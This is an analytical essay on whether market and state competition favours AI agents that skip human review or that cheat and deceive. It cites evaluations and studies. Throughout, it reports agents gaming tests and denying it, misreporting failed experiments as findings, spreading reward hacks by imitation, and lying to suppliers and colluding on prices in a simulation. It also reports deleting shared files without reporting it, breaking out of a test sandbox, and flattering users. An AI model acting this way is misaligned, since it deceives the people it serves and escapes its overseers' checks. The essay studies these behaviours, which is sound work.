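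The answer also varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the agents themselves may have improved less than these figures suggest.

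According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in an earlier OpenAI report involved at least one human intervention. Without people, some of those tasks would presumably have failed.

These failure rates can't go straight into the formula for Ashby, because many failures are obvious. If a program doesn't run, the firm loses some time and tries again. Approval is most valuable for errors that look like success. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) describes one from a test at their research group, Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only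 the conclusion could easily have believed it.

The best models in that test met 65% of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Epoch had left basic chart-making out of the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), found that none of six models met the standard. These results fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and the reply to it, since errors keep people involved in most of the work, but the firm hands over a task once AI does it well enough.

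### When a human partner stops helping

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than people who use AI. If a person with an AI always did better than the AI alone, firms would have a lasting reason to keep people involved. Chess is the best-known case in which the advantage of adding a person disappeared.

For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. As the programs improved, people had less to decide. Now, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the human partner "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". In the formula, *d* has fallen close to zero, so review costs more than it saves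 at any realistic error rate.

They consider chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation, which few other jobs need. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep overall control. But firms also care about how much work gets done in a day. Ashby's reviewers may understand each change and still take all week to approve what Brook's agents finish overnight.

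A better reason to think chess unusual is that its rules define success, whereas a retailer may not know what she wants until she sees it. Anthropic reports that when users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The business professor Ethan Mollick had a similar experience when he asked Claude to turn a famously hard literature course into an engaging website (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game. Claude fixed each problem in minutes but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

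Mollick also told Claude to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Claude examined 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public works projects before they went out to bid. He thought the plan could work, but stopped before finding out whether Claude could run the business. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week would cover what Claude couldn't do. If so, the most competitive version of this firm would still use a little human labor.

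Human involvement can also make results worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better, probably because people overruled it at the wrong times. The experiments mostly involved short decisions and older systems. Still, they suggest that a firm can lose more from review than the reviewer's wages, since a reviewer may also reject good work. Adding that loss to *c* raises the error rate needed to justify review.

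### Which reviews firms drop

If firms weigh costs roughly as in the table, they should drop routine approvals first and keep reviewing decisions where mistakes are expensive. Coding agents are now common enough to test this prediction. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

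Users tend to check an agent's work more closely when a mistake would do more harm. Anthropic reports that they approve almost every individual action but reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. A plan takes longer to read, but a mistake in it can waste hours of work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he lets the agent write all his code without approving each step, but when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each comment before it goes out. A mistake in those comments would affect another team and his own reputation.

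Companies have also moved human review to the end of the job. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for people to review in the morning. This is close to Brook's policy. Nuro's agents have more autonomy than Ashby's, but a person still decides what to accept.

The users who dropped step-by-step approval don't seem to have had more accidents as a result. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, another AI model did the grading, and cautious users may have chosen the check. Still, this comparison and the 25% increase in code changes shipped by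 adopters are together the most direct evidence for the third claim. In software, replacing a person's approval of each action with an automated check probably makes a firm more competitive.

The evidence does not extend to removing people altogether. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems. No published study seems to have randomly assigned some firms to drop their final checks and then followed their growth. Such an experiment would be hard to arrange, but without one, firms that do well after dropping checks may have done so because they had better agents or easier work. Whether rule-breaking agents bring in more business than other agents is a separate question, which belongs to the second half of premise 3.

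Software may also make autonomy look better than it would in other industries, because programmers can test a change and usually undo it. Nearly half of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers' agents in early 2026 were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of all actions, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is least practical. Mistakes are harder to reverse when an agent pays suppliers or answers patients. Firms doing such work have a stronger financial reason to keep their reviewers, provided the firms, rather than the patients, bear the losses.

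## Whether competition rewards deceptive and rule-breaking AI

Brook's agents could work all night without approvals and still follow every rule Ashby's agents follow. The money saved on approvals therefore doesn't show that firms do better if their agents are also free to lie, cheat or break the law, which is the second half of premise 3.

One prediction is that buyers will stop using AI systems that deceive them. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which safety attracts customers and rivals have to match it. *Don't Rely on a Race to the Top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether this is enough, but acknowledges that customers get upset about untrustworthy models and that developers then hurry to fix them.

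The opposite prediction is that cutting corners wins. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and is still one of the largest carmakers. One company's survival is weak evidence of how cheats usually fare. Volkswagen's cheating lasted because its software cut pollution only when it detected a test, and drivers had no reason to complain because they got the performance they had paid for. The other people who breathed the exhaust weren't customers and had no way to complain. Researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, and the scandal then cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

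Which prediction comes true can depend on the chance of discovery. Suppose Brook's agents skip the final tests on each shop and report that they ran them. This saves $30 a shop, but one shop in 200 then breaks down, and a retailer who learns why withdraws $10,000 of future business. If retailers always learn why, skipping the tests costs an average of $50 a shop, which is more than it saves, so honest agents win. Dishonest agents win if retailers learn why only one time in three, because the average cost is then about $17.

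### Who is harmed and who can tell

An AI agent can harm the user who works with it, the firm that deploys and pays for it, or outsiders. Buyers can select against a harm only if they notice it and care about it.

| Who suffers | The buyer can tell | The buyer cannot easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| The user | An agent deletes an afternoon's work. Selection favors safer agents. | An agent praises a weak business plan. Selection can favor the flatterer. |
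| The deploying firm | An agent overpays suppliers, and the accounts show it. Selection favors safer agents. | An agent reports tests it never ran. Selection can favor cheating until the failures come to light. |
| Outsiders | An agent posts fake reviews of a competitor. Selection favors the harm if the firm gains and nobody makes it pay. | An agent copies a competitor's designs unnoticed. Selection favors the harm even if the firm would have objected. |

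Users notice many failings in AI agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about them, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% concerned overeagerness, 17% destructive actions, 9% flattery, and 6% *reward hacking*, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Nearly four-fifths of the incidents caused either no damage or a loss that the user could recover from. But people only complain about failings they notice, so the low figures for flattery and reward hacking could mean either that they are rare or that users miss them.

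Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that users miss a lot of cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In hacking tests that banned certain shortcuts, four of the models cheated in between 9.1% and 14.1% of 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models would not admit to cheating afterward, so a retailer can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated.

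### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writer on the versions the majority picked. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another model checked the resulting texts for falsehoods and other harmful content.

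The table gives results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self exceeded 50%.

| Job and model | Gain in win rate | Share of texts with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7%, 7.2% |
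| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7%, 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success "Moloch's bargain", after Scott Alexander's essay. Their summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14% figure is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches.

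These small shares also limit how much lying can have helped. Llama wrote about three extra false pitches per thousand. Even if each one turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for the checker to flag. On social media, Qwen's extra falsehoods could explain up to 3.1 of its 7.5 points, so lying may have mattered there. Llama, however, became both more popular and more accurate.

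The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches still increased by an average of 18%, and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation stayed level on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But neither they nor the simulated customers received a product. One trained model made up the claim that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone". A customer who unpacked a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, and the seller might then drop the claim. The experiment selected wording using judgments from readers who saw each text once. This resembles how advertisers test two versions and keep the one with more clicks, but it leaves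 out the repeat business that a firm like Brook depends on.

An AI supplier can also limit what its customers select for. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through OpenAI's service, the company rejected their election material. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media material.

### Software that sets prices

In a 2020 paper, Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested simple learning programs that set prices for simulated competitors. Each program adjusted its prices toward whatever had earned it the most. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and answered a price cut with a temporary price war, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models also arrived at high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions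 affected how high. In the first experiment, profit determined which pricing strategies the programs kept, but not which firms survived, since the simulated firms could not go bankrupt or face new competitors. In the second, the models adjusted their own prices based on past results.

German gas stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly their prices moved. Adopters' profit margins rose only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The increase was 28% in an early version of the study.

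This is bad for drivers, but it isn't a case of ruthless firms outgrowing scrupulous ones, because a station that adopted the software alone gained nothing over its neighbor. The practice must have spread for another reason, such as fuel companies expecting higher profits across all their stations. The case also shows a limit to the table above. German drivers could see the harm, because they could look up every station's price on their phones, but this didn't help them if the only other station nearby charged just as much.

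Agents running simulated businesses can misbehave in more ways. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than any earlier model. It also lied to suppliers, promised refunds it didn't pay and, in a version with several competitors, organized price-fixing. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and it faced no courts or competition authorities. A refund on a vending machine snack is only a few dollars, so withholding refunds probably explains little of its lead. The test ranks agents by profit, much as a market might, but it ends after one simulated year, so an agent that cheats its customers doesn't have to find new ones the next year.

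### Cheating that spreads among agents

A practice can also spread by imitation, as when Ashby copied Brook. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, planned in advance, on imitation among AI agents. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and report any impossible task.

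When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told agents that the system labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

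After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. This may be partly because a cheat in the record shows other agents how to get past the faulty test.

Vaid also placed a single persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on the task, and also on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites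 another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a buyer can't assume that one company's agents are always more honest.

In these experiments, an automated check decided what counted as success, and agents copied one another's methods. No agent won customers or went out of business. The results therefore bear mainly on premise 2, that people or systems keep and copy what succeeds, and they are mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Little of the difference remained after the handover, and selection can't build on a trait that disappears with each new agent. A firm could make the habit last by storing accepted work where later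 agents will read it, as most software companies do.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. If Brook did this, its agents could no longer get code accepted just by cheating on the visible tests, so they would have less reason to copy that cheating.

### Flattery

Buyers sometimes reward a harmful trait directly. Tyler Cowen's point that people copy the AIs that please them is only partly reassuring, because flattery pleases people as well as good service does. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

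Flattery can spread without anyone deceiving the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Selection by users had favored flattery, and public ridicule then reversed this. But ridicule works only against flattery that people recognize, so a model that agrees with its users slightly too often could keep its advantage for years.

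Flattery fits Boudry's account of AI as a domesticated product. He writes that companies, regulators and consumers push for obedient and helpful systems, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He is right that sycophancy differs from a drive to dominate, but an agent that spreads by flattering managers can still cost their firm money. Competition would correct this only slowly if managers at rival firms enjoy praise just as much.

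### Cheating rates of models on sale

Models already on the market differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested 20 models in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the high end, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

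The spread in cheating rates easily satisfies Lewontin's condition of variation, but it doesn't show whether selection favors cheating. Under the Price equation, that depends on the covariance between models' cheating and the growth in their use, and the tracker measures only cheating. No published study seems to have compared models' cheating rates with their sales. Such a study would also have to separate the effect of cheating from those of price, ability and brand.

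If these rates carried over to everyday work, Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost certainly cheat within a firm's first five jobs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 125 jobs on average to cheat once. Gemini 3.8 Flash still has customers, perhaps because they don't recognize the cheating, don't mind it, or use the model for jobs that offer little opportunity to cheat. Even an attentive buyer would struggle to tell the best models apart. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal notes that its true rate could be from about 1% to 8%.

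Buyers could also spread cheating unintentionally if it came with something they wanted. That seems more likely to be a low price than greater capability. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training methods instead. Flash is Google's line of cheaper, faster models, and the four open-weight models in the test, which firms can run without paying the developer for each use, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. A firm that chose a model on price alone might get more cheating, much as the simulated market that charged for text got wrong sums. This is only a possibility, because the test covered only 20 models and their developers differ in many other ways.

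Developers can quickly make their models cheat less when they try. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. In July, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a security test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By November, OpenAI had released the model with the lowest cheating rate on the tracker. The July breakout and the November result involve different models and tests, but they fit Boudry's claim that developers retrain their models against deception once someone catches it.

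Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that the tracker will start a race to the top and help firms judge the risks of the models they deploy. Published rates could move some cheating from the right-hand column of the table of harms to the left-hand one. But buyers will have to decide which failings matter most, because the ranking changes from test to test. InternetUA reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but Faisal gives cheating rates of 8.0% to 19.5% for the Gemini 4 family. Gray Swan pays for the public tests but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in both their goodwill and the demand for testing.

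### Whether competition has improved alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has made them safer, because it gave developers a strong reason to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that tests another model in realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery, after which a third model scores the behavior. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called the resulting score the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that developers can improve it step by step. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell substantially at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while their models became more capable.

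The improvement is good evidence against the view that competition must make AI systems steadily less honest. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. A developer without rivals would also want models that follow instructions, and might have spent longer testing them. But markets can also reward early release over safety, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in a passage that Boudry quotes. Competition could both speed up the search for better tools and shorten the time available to use them.

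Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, Grok's original developer, calling it "a different story altogether". xAI faced the same rivals and could have copied their methods. Eight months after he wrote, Grok 4.7 was second from the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking. So competition doesn't force every developer to improve, at least not within a year or two. Rinehart's argument would be much stronger if Grok had been losing customers because of its conduct, but he doesn't claim that it was.

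He also cautions that the trend may not continue as models become more capable. One reason for concern is that audits miss models that misbehave only when nobody is testing them. Another is that developers sell to firms whose interests can conflict with those of the people the firms' agents deal with. Gray Swan also tests for *dark patterns*, tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7%. An online shop may want an agent that never cheats the shop but is very good at talking customers out of canceling a subscription. Competition for that shop's business would reward developers whose agents are better aligned with the owner but treat customers worse.

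## Competition between states

The law constrains competition between states much less than competition between companies. A regulator can fine an online shop whose agent tricks its customers, but nobody can do the same to the United States or China, because a state is subject to an outside court only if it has agreed to be, and a powerful state can ignore the judgment. Premise 4 requires competitive pressure to outweigh the law, among other things, and weaker law makes that condition easier to meet between states.

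Evidence about firms is a poor guide to states for two other reasons. Thousands of firms build online shops, but there are only about 200 states, and perhaps a handful of them could develop the most advanced military AI. States also hardly ever disappear, even when badly governed, whereas firms close every day.

### Copying the winner

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the classic argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), borrowing from the economics of markets. No government protects states from one another, so each must provide its own security, and those that do so less well than their rivals suffer. Waltz didn't assume that leaders are rational. If some states do well, others copy them or fall behind, and competitors become more alike.

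Waltz's example is Prussia, which defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The major continental powers and Japan soon copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers that plans wars in peacetime. Britain and the United States didn't, and Waltz's explanation was that they stood outside the immediate competition. This is plausible, since the sea protected both, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any state that thrives without copying its rivals may also have been outside the competition.

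In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, applied similar reasoning to technology in a view he called *military-economic adaptationism*. People adopt or reject technologies for many reasons, and a single community may choose differently from others for a long time. But communities also compete in war and trade, and over long periods this limits which technologies and institutions last. Dafoe thought that scale explains much of the disagreement among historians. Those who study one town over a decade will mostly see people making choices, while those who study a continent over five centuries will see that almost every community adopted guns.

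Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact in the 1630s and let the country's firearms fall far behind Europe's. This did Japan little harm while no rival threatened it, but American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1873 Japan was conscripting a modern army.

Some writers doubt the long view. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) argues that military historians can treat technology as the cause of events without noticing. The essay *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, collects examples of premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, and concludes that more paths were workable than people tend to assume. Modern states watch one another much more closely, so such divergence is probably harder now. Still, democracies, monarchies and one-party states all run advanced armies. Competition may force every major power to acquire military AI without determining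 how much of what it does a person must approve.

### Pressure without conquest

Waltz himself noted that states die far less often than firms. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, but violent state death has been rare since 1945. Fazal attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Governments still seize territory, as Russia has in Ukraine, but they very rarely absorb a whole country.

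Even before 1945, conquest often eliminated states for reasons unrelated to their institutions. Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die. Poland ceased to exist in 1939 largely because it lay between Germany and the Soviet Union, and a better general staff would probably not have saved it. Such deaths don't meet Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement for selection, because they resulted mainly from the states' location rather than the quality of their institutions.

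Selection can occur even if every state survives. A country whose economy grows faster gains on its rivals, as Brook did on Ashby. Governments may also copy whatever practices worked for the winner of the last war. Lewontin's conditions then hold for those practices, as they did for the Prussian general staff.

Fear of a rival can give a state an incentive to build weapons without any selection taking place. In the late 1950s, many American politicians pressed for more long-range missiles because they believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, when in fact the United States was. Nobody was copying a success, because no missile had won a war. A firm that made such a mistake would eventually lose money, but a state may never fight the war that would expose its mistake.

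Wars are too rare to provide much evidence about which armies are more effective. Suppose loosely supervised weapons give a side a 60% chance of winning against an otherwise equal opponent. After three wars, there is a 35% chance that the closely supervised side has won most of them, and other governments may then copy the less effective army. After 101 wars, that chance would be about 2%. Firms easily get that many trials, but great powers may not fight even three comparable wars in a century.

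A state with few rivals can also benefit from hurting one of them, as in Schaffer's example of the two bakeries. In 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, although American chipmakers lost customers as a result.

Competition between states can spread a practice quickly without testing whether it works. This weakens the claim that selection among states favors unsupervised AI because it performs better. The risk remains, though, because governments that fear falling behind may adopt unsupervised AI even if it performs worse.

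### Faster weapons and predictable ones

The military case for autonomy rests mainly on speed. A missile flying at 700 meters a second covers 20 kilometers in about 29 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only two in that time, too few to stop twenty missiles. For this reason, navies have had guns that can fire without approval since about 1980. Jamming strengthens the case because it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, after which the drone is useful only if it can finish its task alone.

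These examples come from the parts of war where seconds matter. They don't show that an army gains by letting software choose targets in a city, which officers may spend days doing, or decide whether to start a war.

Commanders also have selfish reasons to want weapons they can predict. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An army that destroys its own aircraft suffers the loss itself, so competition should favor correcting the mistake. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

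An army can have both speed and predictability if it lets a weapon act without approval but limits when and where it can do so. For example, it might let the weapon act for only ten minutes and over one marked stretch of sea. However, the army has less reason of its own to impose such limits when enemy civilians would suffer the harm from an error.

The advantage of better weapons may also be smaller than it looks. The Dupuy Institute, which continues the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy, thinks people will probably keep offsetting deadlier weapons by changing how they fight. Robotics and AI might then lead to costly, indecisive battles.

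Commanders who want control favor limits they set themselves but may see a manufacturer's limits as a fault, so they don't always prefer a constrained system. The Pentagon and Anthropic spent most of 2026 in court over limits set by Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to supply it with advanced AI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

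The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic top-secret clearance while the company limited Claude's use in autonomous warfare and surveillance. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

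In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He told Anthropic on February 24 that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

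Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, concluding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it in public. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon could test each new version first. The Pentagon was still negotiating one day after it signed the designation, and its chief negotiator wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

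On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The 2018 law at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over Claude's role in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. On the point about installed models, they said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

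The rulings conflict less on the law than the headlines suggested, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the appeals court held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term, while Lin held that it acted because of the company's public criticism.

If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon selected against a constraint. If Lin is right, it selected against speaking out, and a company with the same two limits but a quieter chief executive might have escaped the designation. Even on her account, Anthropic would probably have lost the contract over the limits, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about them.

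On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published on November 20, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The ruling against Anthropic stood in the meantime, so Claude remained excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

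### Which suppliers gained

Other suppliers took Anthropic's place. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on August 31 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini. Less than two weeks later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move away from Claude as nearly complete. Four suppliers are too few to test statistically whether constraints hurt a company's sales, but in this case the documents give the reason for the switch.

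The two limits were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. In principle, the Pentagon could have selected against those terms without any change to how AI models behave. But Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that records obtained by The Intercept show the military also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Meeting that request requires changing the model itself.

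Joel Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, offers the best defense of its choice. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026), he argues that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is again the commander's wish for predictability, which is a good reason to buy from another vendor but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in non-military work.

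The wider ban also threatened Anthropic most. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Government lawyers later conceded that the designation at issue in Lin's court didn't stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A state can thus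 affect a supplier's fitness far more than its own spending would.

The Pentagon chose its suppliers deliberately, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection, but its choice can still affect which traits spread among suppliers. Judge Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that gives up a limit on how its AI is used for that reason is acting out of fear, much as states do, and may do so before anyone asks.

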